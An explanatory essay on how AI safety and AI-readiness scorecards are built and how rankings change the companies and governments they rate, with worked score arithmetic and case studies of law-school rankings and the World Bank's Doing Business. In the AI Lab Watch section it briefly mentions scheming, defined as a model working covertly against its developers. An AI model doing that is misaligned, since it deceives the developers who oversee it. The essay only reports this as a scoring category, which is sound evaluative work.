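# How rankings of AI safety and readiness change the governments and companies they rank

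## Who ranks AI companies and governments, and how the scores are made

Rankings of AI safety and AI readiness are public scorecards. An outside organisation gathers evidence about a set of AI companies or governments, scores it, and publishes the results so readers can compare them. Company scorecards cover matters such as how a firm tests its models for dangerous abilities, how much it discloses, and who inside the firm can stop a release. Country scorecards cover national strategies, laws, computing infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. Nonprofits, university groups and consultancies produce most of the scorecards, and these organisations have no power to fine companies or impose rules on governments.

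A score therefore influences a company or government only through the people who use it and whose opinion that company or government cares about. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, says it publishes its *AI Safety Index* (2026) to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", and it intends the index for policymakers and the public. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) hope *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* will reach policymakers, journalists, clients, consumers and investors. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) count national governments, UNESCO and the G20 among the users of the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights publishes. The index publishers also write for the companies they score. The Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of ways to improve its next score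 "with relatively modest effort".

An indicator is one item that an evaluator scores, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. A composite index is a weighted sum of many indicators, so it depends on the evaluator's choice of weights as well as on the facts. A grade, or rating, measures each company against a fixed standard, and in principle every company could earn an A or every company could fail. A ranking orders companies from best to worst, so one can rise only if another falls.

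A company's rank can therefore fall while its score rises. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Meta scored 1.06 on a scale that runs up to 4.3 and came fifth of seven companies. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), it scored 1.10 but came sixth of eight, because Z.ai, a Chinese developer listed in the earlier edition as Zhipu AI, had risen from 0.62 to 1.12. Meta's rise of 0.04 is tiny and may reflect one reviewer's change of mind, but a company could also drop in rank after a large rise if a competitor overtook it. Between December 2025 and July 2026, Alibaba Cloud's score fell from 0.98 to 0.87, but its rank rose from eighth to sixth because xAI and DeepSeek fell further. Either company could truthfully report progress or decline, depending on whether it cited its score or its rank.

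### The AI Safety Index, step by step

In the July 2026 edition, the fourth, the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, the Chinese firms Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, and Mistral of Paris. It chose them based on how their models ranked on Arena, a public leaderboard, on 11 April 2026, and on their continued investment in the most capable systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the leading group on that date, but the Institute kept it in for one more edition.

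The Index has 37 indicators in six domains, and the domains draw on rather different kinds of evidence:

- **Risk Assessment** (six indicators) concerns tests that a company has actually run on its flagship models. Does it look for abilities such as cyberattack or autonomous replication? Does it run controlled trials of how far a model helps people to do real-world harm? Do outsiders get to test the model before release?
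- **Current Harms** (nine) leans on outcomes, including results on four sets of public safety benchmarks. Two of the nine are new in this edition: the company's record of serious incidents, and military use of its models.
- **Safety Frameworks** (four) is about documents. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do at given thresholds.
- **Existential Safety** (four) covers plans and research for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
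- **Governance and Accountability** (four) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information Sharing** (ten) ranges from publishing a model's standing instructions to the company's stance on safety legislation. Some items here are close to yes-or-no facts, among them whether the company completed the Institute's own survey.

Staff at the Institute collected public material up to 3 June 2026: the technical documents that companies release with a model, research papers, policies, interviews and testimony by executives, and press investigations. In April they also emailed the companies a 35-question survey on things that firms rarely publish, such as internal whistleblowing rules and financial ties to outside testers. Five of the nine companies answered: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai.

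The staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets, one set per domain, and gave them to seven outside reviewers, including Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. To help the reviewers judge firms working under different laws, the sheets also set out the relevant Chinese rules, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and several US state laws. Reviewers give each company one letter grade per domain, from A+ to F, though not every reviewer grades every domain. The sheets describe what each grade requires in absolute terms, but the Institute doesn't fix the weights of the indicators, so a reviewer can give outside testing more weight than rewards for reporting flaws, for example.

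The 37 indicators organise the evidence and are not combined by a formula. No number is assigned until an expert has read all the evidence and chosen a letter grade. This makes the Index less mechanical than most composite indices, and harder for an outsider to recompute.

After that the procedure is plain arithmetic. The Institute converts letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale (A+ is 4.3, A is 4.0, A- is 3.7, B+ is 3.3, and so on down to 0 for F), averages the reviewers' marks within each domain, and then averages the six domain scores. Anthropic's printed letters in July 2026 were C+ for Risk Assessment, B- for Current Harms, B- for Safety Frameworks, D+ for Existential Safety, B for Governance and B+ for Information Sharing. Averaging them gives

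(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 15.3 / 6 = 2.55.

The published score is 2.66. The gap of 0.11 comes from rounding: the Institute averages the exact domain scores, and the letters are only a coarser display of them. They also seem to be rounded down. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives OpenAI's exact score for Risk Assessment as 2.54, which is nearer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), and the printed grade is C+. If letters always round down, then averaging them should understate every company's score, and it does:

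| Company | Published score | Published grade | Average of the six printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.55 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 1.95 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | 0.68 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.23 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.12 |

Because scores are rounded down to a letter grade, a small change near a boundary can change the grade. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in July 2026, which lowered its grade from C+ to C. The Institute's own report is inconsistent about the July grade, giving a C in the score table and a C+ in the text below it.

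Z.ai ranks fifth and Alibaba Cloud sixth, with overall scores 0.01 apart. Averaging their printed letter grades would reverse the order, because Alibaba Cloud has a D- in Governance where Z.ai has an F. But an F covers any score from 0 up to 0.7, and Z.ai's published total is only possible if reviewers gave it a fair amount of credit within its three Fs. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company from F to D-, a change of 0.7 points, the company's domain score would rise by 0.1 and its overall score by about 0.017, which is more than the gap between the two companies. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can work out how far the reviewers disagreed or put a margin of error on the difference. It is reasonable to treat the two companies as tied, since both have an overall grade of D-.

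Google DeepMind scores 0.69 higher than Meta, and one reviewer's change of mind would not close that gap. The Index is good evidence that three companies lead and that Meta is some way behind them, but it does not reliably show the exact order lower down.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten, so Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing offsets its D+ in Existential Safety. Counting Existential Safety double would lower Anthropic's score from 2.55 to 2.37, and the evidence doesn't show which weighting is right.

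### Other scorecards for companies

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scores only the safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, marked the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, with a written reason and a supporting quotation. A statement that the company "may consider" a measure scores lower than a commitment to take it. A formula with fixed weights combines the marks into a total, and four dimensions each make up a quarter of it: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The team publishes its reasoning for all 780 marks, so a company can dispute a particular mark.

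Anthropic scores highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median is 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, is last with 8%. The scores are low partly because the criteria are, as Stelling and colleagues describe them, aspirational. A company that adopted its competitors' best existing provision on every criterion would still score only 51%. The scores are also dated. Anthropic's is for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI has since updated its public ratings, in July 2026.

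SaferAI ranks Meta (21%) just ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the Future of Life Institute ranks DeepMind far ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope. They count only what a framework commits the company to, and DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording, while the broader scorecards also credit research output and the documents that accompany a model. Scope surely explains most of the difference, but Meta's one-point lead also depends on weighting SaferAI's four dimensions equally. Meta scores 23, 27, 20 and 15% on them, and DeepMind scores 22, 21, 27 and 11%. If the third dimension, risk treatment, counted twice, DeepMind would lead by 21.6 to 21.0. The Institute's reviewers, who use SaferAI's indicators for their own Safety Frameworks domain but do their own grading, gave DeepMind a C and Meta a C- in July 2026.

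The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman produced AI Lab Watch alone. The July version of AI Lab Watch (2025) scores seven companies in seven categories and publishes the weights: 27% for risk assessment, 21% for preventing scheming (a model working covertly against its developers), 14% for boosting safety research, and smaller shares for preventing misuse, securing models against theft, sharing information about risks, and planning. Anthropic scored 27%, DeepMind 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. Readers can use the weights to see where a total comes from. About 12 of Anthropic's 27 points come from risk assessment and 9.5 from boosting safety research. Its 3% score for preventing scheming, the second most heavily weighted category, adds less than one point. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that "I don't feel great about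 the numbers" and that he saw the site mainly as a collection of information. When asked why the numbers then take up so much of it, he replied that they were much better than nothing, or than any existing substitute. He last updated the site in September 2025, so its scores predate most of the models now in use.

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have used the Foundation Model Transparency Index to score developers of foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build products on. The index measures what developers disclose, which is a narrower subject than safety. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point: 34 on the resources that go into a model, such as training data, labour and energy; 30 on the model itself, including its risks and the tests for them; and 36 on its use after release. Wan and colleagues define their indicators more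 precisely than the other evaluators do, giving each one a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a disclosure that does.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, thirteen companies averaged 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The score measures openness, so a company can earn many of the points by fully describing a poor practice, and a careful but secretive company will miss them. It also partly measures effort, since companies that prepared their own transparency reports did considerably better than those for which the researchers had to gather the information.

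The average was down from 58 in 2024, partly because a few companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that this was also the first edition to change the indicators, adding new ones and making several others harder to meet. It scored four companies for the first time, and three of them landed well below the average. The averages alone don't show how much of the decline came from companies disclosing less and how much came from the changed indicators.

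These scorecards all rate companies, but a newer kind rates individual models. On 2 December, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) described a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents, carrying out tasks on their own. The results differed widely between models, and those that anyone can download did worst. A company with several models could appear several times in such a table.

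### Indices of governments

Country indices are older and much wider in coverage, and they mostly measure things other than safety. The largest is the Government AI Readiness Index, now in its eighth edition. Iida and colleagues scored 195 countries on 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, adoption in the public sector, development and diffusion through the economy, and resilience. The new edition measures to what extent a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", while earlier editions measured how ready it was to use AI in public services.

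Two of the index's six pillars address safety. The governance pillar covers the protection of people's rights, and the resilience pillar covers preparation for new risks to national safety and security. The other four concern the ability to make policy and to build, buy and spread the technology. The United States ranks first, which Iida and colleagues attribute to its private sector, research institutions and computing power. A high rank indicates that a government is well placed to use AI, but gives little indication of whether the country restrains dangerous systems.

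Many of the inputs are other people's indices, as in most composite indices of countries. *Data Critique*, a University of California, Los Angeles web page on the 2024 edition, lists the sources for one pillar, which include a United Nations telecommunications index, the Top500 list of supercomputers, a mobile connectivity index and a World Economic Forum survey of executives. Any error or judgement in these sources carries over into the readiness score, where few readers would think to look for it.

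China's position shows that a rank can be an unreliable measure of a country's readiness. China is 8th in the January 2026 text, up from 23rd in 2024, but Oxford Insights changed the index's question and framework between those editions. The fifteen-place rise therefore combines any change in China with the changes in method. Iida and colleagues add that China's true position is probably higher still, because outsiders have limited access to data on Chinese government projects. The January text also replaced a version published in December. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that China was 6th in that earlier version, with 75.55 points out of 100. The article focused on the Philippines, which rose seven places to 49th with 57.76 points, and an index like this generates similar national news in many countries at once.

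The Global Index on Responsible AI comes closer to measuring protection. The Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation based in South Africa, published the first edition in 2024, covering 138 countries. It assessed 19 thematic areas, grouped under human rights, AI governance, and national capacity. In each area, researchers looked for three kinds of evidence: government frameworks such as laws and policies, government actions, and the work of bodies outside government, such as universities and civil society groups. A country with good laws but little computing power can score well on this index, which is hardly possible on the readiness index. However, the index focuses on rights and accountability, and only a small part of it covers the catastrophic risks that dominate the company scorecards.

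The AI Governance International Evaluation Index, or AGILE Index, comes from a Beijing-based team led by Yi Zeng, who is also one of the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers. It began in February 2024 with 14 countries. *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) covers 40, the fewest of the three indexes. It uses 43 indicators across 17 dimensions and four pillars: the level of AI development, the environment for governance, the instruments of governance, and their effectiveness. It scores development as well as rules because it assesses how well a country's governance keeps up with its AI.

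None of the three grades the safety of the AI systems that a country's companies build, and a jurisdiction can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other. The Future of Life Institute regards the European Union as a leader in regulating AI safety, but it placed Mistral, the leading European developer, last of nine companies. The United States ranks first for readiness, and its companies include the one at the top of the Institute's table and one of the three that failed.

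## How being ranked changes the ranked

People often change their behavior because someone is evaluating, observing or measuring them, an effect social scientists call reactivity. The US psychologist Donald Campbell described it as a source of error in a 1957 paper on experiments in social settings, because a reactive measure changes what the researcher is trying to measure. The handbook he later wrote with Julian Stanley, Campbell and Stanley (1966), lists "reactive arrangements" among the problems that can stop a result from holding outside the experiment. In one of its examples, a trial of a slimming treatment, the first weigh-in may prompt people to lose weight before treatment begins.

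Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a paper from the 1970s, discusses the same problem in the New Jersey Negative Income Tax Experiment, one of the best-known social experiments of its time. The experiment guaranteed poor families an income for three years, and its main finding was that people with jobs did not work less. The families had no score to raise, but they knew that they were exceptions and that the public was watching, and some had given television interviews. Campbell reported that critics suspected the families kept working to make a good impression, and thought families in a permanent national scheme would have no such motive. Questionnaires can also affect the people who answer them. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes compelling evidence that people react emotionally when they answer questions about their own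 illness.

In *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied reactivity, which Campbell had wanted to keep out of his results, and used it to explain what public rankings do to the organisations on them.

### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and performativity

Three other ideas often appear alongside reactivity, and writers sometimes treat them as the same thing.

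Goodhart's law is about statistical relationships. Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a regularity in economic data tends to break down once officials rely on it for control. In Britain, past data had shown a fairly steady link between interest rates and the demand for money, but the link broke down in the early 1970s, when officials tried to use it to guide monetary policy. This wasn't reactivity, because banks and borrowers had changed their behaviour in response to new lending conditions, not because anyone was grading them.

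Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell compared Chicago's voting and census figures. People trusted the census more than the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He attributed this to how the figures were used. Jobs, money and power had always depended on votes, while for decades politicians had made almost no use of the census, even to redraw electoral districts. The example fits Campbell's law but isn't a case of reactivity, because a party worker can falsify a count without changing how voters behave. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

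Performativity means that a theory helps bring about the world it describes. The usual example is the Black–Scholes–Merton formula for pricing stock options. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo (2003) traced how Chicago traders began using the formula in the 1970s, after which market prices moved closer to its predictions. Unlike a ranking, the formula didn't assess the traders, so they had no grade to improve.

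A published ranking can produce all of these effects, which is probably why people confuse them. But Goodhart's law and Campbell's law both predict damage, while reactivity covers any change in behaviour, including the improvements an evaluator hopes for.

### A worse description and a better company

Espeland and Sauder stress that reactivity spoils a measure if its purpose is to describe, but that a measure meant to improve conduct fails if nobody reacts to it.

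A ranking can lead companies to improve and also make its own indicators less informative. Suppose three of ten companies publish a whistleblowing policy, and only those three protect staff who report problems. An evaluator then starts giving credit for publishing a policy. Soon nine companies publish one, and five of the nine protect their staff. Two more companies now protect whistleblowers, which is a real gain. But every company with a published policy used to protect its staff, and now only 56% do.

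The Future of Life Institute wants its AI Safety Index to put pressure on companies and, according to the 2024 edition, to help the public tell genuine safety measures from empty claims. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, welcomed the Index in a statement published by the Institute, partly because he thought it could encourage companies to adopt their competitors' best practices. If they do, the Institute will need better evidence than before to tell which companies are committed to safety.

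### The law school study

US News & World Report, an American magazine, published its first college ranking in 1983, based only on reputation. It began to add statistics in 1988, and in 1990 it started an annual issue on graduate and professional schools, including law schools. Its formula for law schools had four parts:

| Component | Weight | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 40% | Surveys of academics, and of lawyers and judges |
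| Selectivity | 25% | Entrance test scores, college grades, share of applicants admitted |
| Placement | 20% | Graduates in work, pass rates in the bar exam |
| Faculty resources | 15% | Spending per student, ratio of students to teachers, library |

Espeland and Sauder conducted 136 interviews with law school staff in two waves. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), a conversation with the organisation scholar José Ossandón, Espeland says a former law school dean told her how much the rankings affected his field. The rankings were still fairly new, so staff with long careers could compare law schools before and after them. She also recalls that the magazine that published the rankings scored every school by the same formula. A school that trained lawyers for public service, or admitted people the profession had long excluded, lost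 points for succeeding at its chosen mission.

From the interviews they identified two mechanisms by which a ranking changes the schools on it: self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration.

### How a rank can come true

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. Suppose two law schools are equally good, but chance ranks one ten places higher. Espeland and Sauder found four ways the higher-ranked school might come to deserve its place.

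Outside audiences act on the rank. Law school is expensive, and few applicants know the schools at first hand. Asked how he defined a prestigious school, one second-year student named US News and called it "the only way to go". Applicants with high test scores choose the higher-ranked school, which raises its average score and helps its rank, because selectivity makes up a quarter of the formula. Espeland thinks the deans' early resistance failed because they couldn't control who applied or where students chose to go. In her account, the applicants had the least power of anyone involved, yet their choices forced the deans to pay attention to the rankings.

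Old ranks also influence the reputation surveys. US News asked academics and lawyers to rate a long list of law schools, and most of them knew only a few well. For the rest, they could easily go by last year's rank. To give them something else to go by, many schools spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on glossy brochures sent only to staff at other law schools, according to Espeland and Sauder in *Rating the rankings* (2009). One dean said he threw these straight into the recycling, and most administrators admitted that they rarely read the ones they received. They kept sending their own because they feared their school would drop in the rankings if they stopped.

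Some universities also increase a law school's budget when its rank rises, and a dean can ask for more money by arguing that it would improve the school's rank. Spending per student is part of the ranking formula, so the extra money directly improves the next score.

Finally, schools alter their admissions, their programmes and sometimes their mission to fit what US News counts, and over time they come to resemble the magazine's idea of a good law school. This is closer to performativity than to a false belief that comes true. It can happen without anyone being mistaken about a particular school, as long as every school treats the US News formula as a plan.

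How long a mistake lasts depends on how strongly each part of the formula follows last year's score. Take a 100-point scale on which an error lifts a school by 5 points for one year, and suppose that people who answer the reputation survey raise their marks by half of that. Reputation has a weight of 40%, so the error adds

0.4 × 0.5 × 5 = 1 point

in the following year, 0.2 in the year after that, and then almost nothing. Now suppose that the other three parts of the formula follow last year's score at half strength too. The same error adds 2.5 points in the next year, then 1.25, then 0.63, and in total as much again as the original mistake. The error would become permanent only if every part responded in full. These response rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for all four parts, but the arithmetic suggests that the reputation survey alone can't keep a wrong rank in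 place for long. It takes applicants, employers and university budgets moving in the same direction.

### What happens when quality becomes a number

Commensuration means turning different qualities into quantities on one common scale. It does three things to a law school.

A ranking reduces a school to a number that leaves out its history and circumstances, which makes it easy to pass on to a trustee or legislator who has never visited. Sauder describes meetings at his university where he could have pointed out many problems with the figures but felt pressure not to, because then nothing would get done. In Ossandón and colleagues, Espeland adds that evaluations look more certain the further they get from the people who made them. A department knows how much argument went into its judgement, but people three levels up see only the result.

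Ranking also makes small gaps visible. Many law schools have similar scores, so a difference of a tenth of a point on one criterion can change a school's rank or move it into another tier. Espeland and Sauder report that administrators knew such differences came from the method of measurement, but fought over them because they knew students and legislators would act on them. Sauder would advise a dean to teach people that a change of one place means nothing and a change of ten may mean something.

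A ranking also hides whatever it doesn't measure. The US News formula had no measure of teaching or of students' experience of a school. Deans told researchers at length what made their schools unusual, and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at the rank. Readers of the table don't see the choice of weights either. Jeffrey Stake, a law professor at Indiana University, built an online "Ranking Game" that lets users choose their own criteria and weights. They can rank law schools by bar exam results and publications, or by whether there is a Tibetan restaurant within 600 metres, and the lists look equally precise.

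A ranking, unlike a grade, also adds competition. On Think Tanks' *Have you ever thought about rankings as a social phenomenon* (2021), written by a sociologist at Bielefeld University, points out that a good reputation need not be scarce, but a table with only one first place makes it scarce. Regular publication then forces those ranked to keep competing. The article also argues that rankings create the competition they appear to report. That seems too strong for law schools, which had competed for students and prestige long before 1990. In Sauder's account, a formal order of status replaced an informal one. Everyone, including the schools, could now see each year exactly which schools were ahead of which.

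Espeland now thinks the 2007 framework gives too little weight to how numbers help create the thing they measure. Sauder prefers to call the framework's two mechanisms concepts rather than a model. That description is fair, because researchers can use the mechanisms to decide where to look for effects but not to predict how large the effects will be.

### Scholarships, careers offices and jobs

The clearest effects were on how schools spent money. Espeland and Sauder found that many law schools had increased scholarships for students with high test scores and cut those based on financial need. This shift follows from the ranking formula, which counts the average score of the class. A scholarship for an applicant with a high score can raise that average, but one for a poor applicant with an ordinary score does not help the school's rank. Administrators also said they would rather have spent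 the brochure money on new programmes, salaries, scholarships or lower fees.

The work of careers staff also changed. They had spent most of their time advising students and building contacts with employers, but now spent much more of it finding out whether every graduate had a job, because each one they couldn't trace might lower the placement figure. Some described a conflict of interest, because a student with a poor offer might do better to wait, but would count as employed when the school reported its numbers if they accepted it. Staff who failed to improve the figures could lose their jobs, and associate deans knew colleagues who had.

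One dean said that people prefaced almost every decision with "How will this affect our ranking?" Search committees asked candidates for dean what they would do about the rankings or about the school's reputation, which meant much the same thing. Sauder suspects that later deans feel less torn than those he interviewed because they have never run a school without a rank to worry about, but he offers this as a question for research.

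Some schools also manipulated the figures they reported. The shift in scholarships let schools admit classes with higher test scores without falsifying anything, but it hurt applicants who needed help with the fees.

### How far the evidence goes

Interviews are good evidence of how people understood their choices, but weaker evidence of what caused them. A dean who cut need-based aid to compete for students might have done so without US News, and rankings are easy to blame for unpopular decisions. The accounts are still hard to dismiss, because people in different jobs at different schools described the same pressures, and several described practices that reflected badly on them. But Espeland recalls that some people praised the project and then refused to let her study their own school, and nobody knows whether those schools reacted to the rankings more or less than the ones she studied.

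The larger problem is the lack of a comparison group. US News ranked law schools across the whole country, so there was no similar set of unranked American schools to compare them with, and the comparison with earlier years relied largely on memory. Sauder and Ryon Lancaster (2006) analysed admissions data and found that rankings significantly affected the decisions of both prospective students and schools. This supports the argument about applicants, but it doesn't show how much of the change in scholarships or careers offices came from the rankings.

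Law schools were also an extreme case because they had one dominant ranking, while business schools have half a dozen prominent ones. Espeland and Sauder report that this gives business schools more freedom, because a random drop in one ranking matters less and a school can build its reputation on the ranking that suits it best. AI companies are closer to business schools in this respect, since they also have several evaluators.

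Supporters make a strong case that the rankings gave people more information. Before US News ranked law schools, an applicant without lawyers in the family had to rely on hearsay and the schools' marketing. The rankings offered comparisons that were otherwise unavailable, and they pushed schools to produce figures on admissions and jobs that alumni, employers and legislators could examine. Supporters also argue that schools can use the comparisons to find and address their weaknesses. Critics reply that bad information isn't necessarily better than less information.

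Part of this dispute is over how to judge the same facts. When careers staff track down every graduate, applicants get a more complete employment figure and current students get less advice. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many applicants use the figure and how honestly the school reports it, and the interviews can't settle either question. The supporters' case is much weaker for the brochures, which were expensive and informed almost nobody.

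### Which of these routes could reach an AI company

Law school rankings reinforced themselves because applicants used them to choose schools, and those applicants' test scores then counted toward the next ranking. The AI Safety Index has no indicator for sales, share price or the overall quality of recruits. Customers or investors who act on a grade may put pressure on a company, but they don't directly change the facts that reviewers will see in the next edition. A low grade is therefore less likely to reinforce itself than a low law school rank was.

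Companies could still change to fit a ranking's criteria, even without an outside audience. Managers who followed the Future of Life Institute's recommendations, such as replacing qualitative risk thresholds with measurable ones, would bring their company closer to the reviewers' idea of a safe one. Whether that made the company safer would depend on how good the idea is, and the Institute warns that its focus on documents may undervalue things like safety culture.

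Past grades may also influence new ones through reviewers who remember them. Most of the Institute's panel for the July 2026 edition had graded these companies before, and Robert Trager was the only new member. The reviewers have less reason to rely on past results than the lawyers who filled in the US News survey, because they receive detailed evidence on every company. Of the eight companies that appeared in both editions, five received a different overall letter in July, four of them lower and one higher. The reviewers are therefore not simply copying old grades, but they could still give a familiar leader the benefit of the doubt. Nobody has tested for that, for example by having some reviewers grade the evidence without the company's name.

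A low grade could lead to another by discouraging safety researchers from joining a company, since the Index gives credit for the safety research they publish. In July the reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and the Institute recommended that the company build one. If safety researchers avoid companies with an F, xAI will find this harder, and its next grade may suffer. This is plausible, but there is no published evidence yet that researchers choose employers by these grades.

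There is slightly more evidence about customers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) presented the July grades to business readers as a question of vendor governance, which companies consider when they choose a supplier. The article also warned that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use, which a buyer may care about more than a developer's whistleblowing policy. So the grades have reached people who buy AI systems, but no public evidence shows that any of them changed supplier, or that investors moved money, because of a grade.

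## Why governments change policy to climb a ranking

Governments have rewritten laws to improve their rank without waiting for proof that investors or voters act on it. The best-studied case is Doing Business, an annual World Bank report that scored how quickly and cheaply a small or medium-sized firm could complete tasks such as registering, getting a construction permit and enforcing a contract. The Bank had no explicit mandate over national business rules, yet presidents publicly named the rank they wanted, and dozens of governments set up committees that used its indicators.

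The political scientists Judith Kelley and Beth Simmons attribute these policy changes to social pressure, meaning information that changes the views of an audience the government cares about. In *Introduction* (2019), they argue that indicators work mainly through repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons tested the theory on Doing Business in *The Power of Ranking* (2019), using press statements, regressions, an experiment on investors and a case study of India.

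### From a published rank to a new law

According to the theory, an evaluator publishes a comparison, an audience notices it, officials worry about their reputation or about losing investment, and the government changes policy. The process can stop at any step.

Governments change policy to climb a ranking only if the comparison is simple and repeated. The World Bank had put data on business rules online for several years before it published a full ranking. After that, leaders of Algeria, Mali, Malawi and other countries reportedly asked it how to improve their standing, which is a narrower question than how to regulate well. "As in sports, once you start keeping score everyone wants to win," Bank staff wrote in 2005. A table that appeared only once would give officials less reason to act, because no later edition would show their progress.

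Doing Business was hard to miss among competing rankings. Doshi and colleagues searched more than 50,000 online media sources and found that it received 65% of all mentions of eight competing indices. It also carried the World Bank's name. Broome, Homolar and Kranke (2017), who harshly criticise the ranking in *Bad science*, argue that tables from international organisations gain influence from those organisations' expert status despite serious flaws in method. A consultancy or nonprofit that ranks countries on AI has less of this authority.

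Officials must then believe that the audience matters. A minister who expects investors to read the table will act even if no investor does. Officials should worry least where ranks hardly move, and Broome and colleagues point out that the top and bottom ranks of Doing Business stayed fairly stable. Doshi and colleagues expect the strongest reaction from middle-tier emerging economies that want to attract business. A government can also challenge the ranking itself. After pressure from China, a review panel recommended in 2013 that the World Bank drop the ranks, but the Bank kept them.

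Finally, officials have to be willing and able to change what the evaluator scores. Some profit from red tape and would rather keep it. Their ability to change a score depends on the indicators. According to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, 62.5% of the weight in the overall score fell on counts of time, cost, procedures or documents. A ministry can often cut these by decree, but it can't do much about the number of AI companies in the country before the next edition of a ranking. Officials may also try to change the data instead of the policy, as some did when they pressed the Bank to alter its figures.

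Some of the pressure was financial. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, used several Doing Business indicators when it awarded funding, so a better score could help a poor country get more aid. In an earlier test of the theory, *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) found that countries were more likely to criminalize human trafficking once the United States covered them in its annual report on the subject, and also once it put them on a watch list. But here too, governments on the watch list may have worried about other consequences as well as embarrassment.

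### Target ranks and reform committees

To see whether officials cared about the index, Doshi and colleagues collected English-language press stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials on it. They found 51, from 26 countries. Heads of state made up 14% of the officials, and ministers or their deputies another 47%. In half of the countries, officials committed the government to a particular rank. Indonesia's president wanted to go from 109th to 40th. Kazakhstan and Serbia were aiming for the top 30, and Vladimir Putin had decreed that Russia should rise from 120th in 2011 to 50th in 2015 and 20th in 2018. Serbia's prime minister said that a better position would attract investors, which is the reason the theory predicts.

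This sample contains only stories in which an official talked about the index, so it can't show how many governments ignored it. But the Independent Evaluation Group, the Bank's own evaluator, reports that many governments set explicit target ranks, some of which appear in the agreements that set out the Bank's work in a country.

By 2015 more than 50 countries, from Rwanda to the United Kingdom, had a committee that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues compared them with the rest over the years 2007 to 2014:

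| | With a committee | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, net of changes for the worse | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Places gained per reform in the following year | about 1.03 | about 0.55 |
| Change in rank over the period | up 11 | down 13 |

The middle row comes from regressions that predict a country's rank from its previous rank, its reforms and the year. Multiplying the first two rows gives about 2.8 places a year from reforms for a country with a committee (2.7 × 1.03) and about 0.7 for one without (1.2 × 0.55). Countries with a committee gained about four times as many places, and slightly more of the difference comes from making more reforms than from gaining more places per reform. Countries needed some of these gains just to keep their position, because others were reforming too.

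Governments that formed committees may have been keener to climb, and might have done so without them. Doshi and colleagues found that countries with and without committees were similar in income, growth, type of government, World Bank loans and initial rank, which rules out some explanations. But nobody recorded how keen each government was. There is also no record of when the committees started, only a list of those that existed in 2015, so we can't check whether a country climbed faster after forming one. The list may also make committees look more effective than they were, if governments dissolved the ones that achieved nothing.

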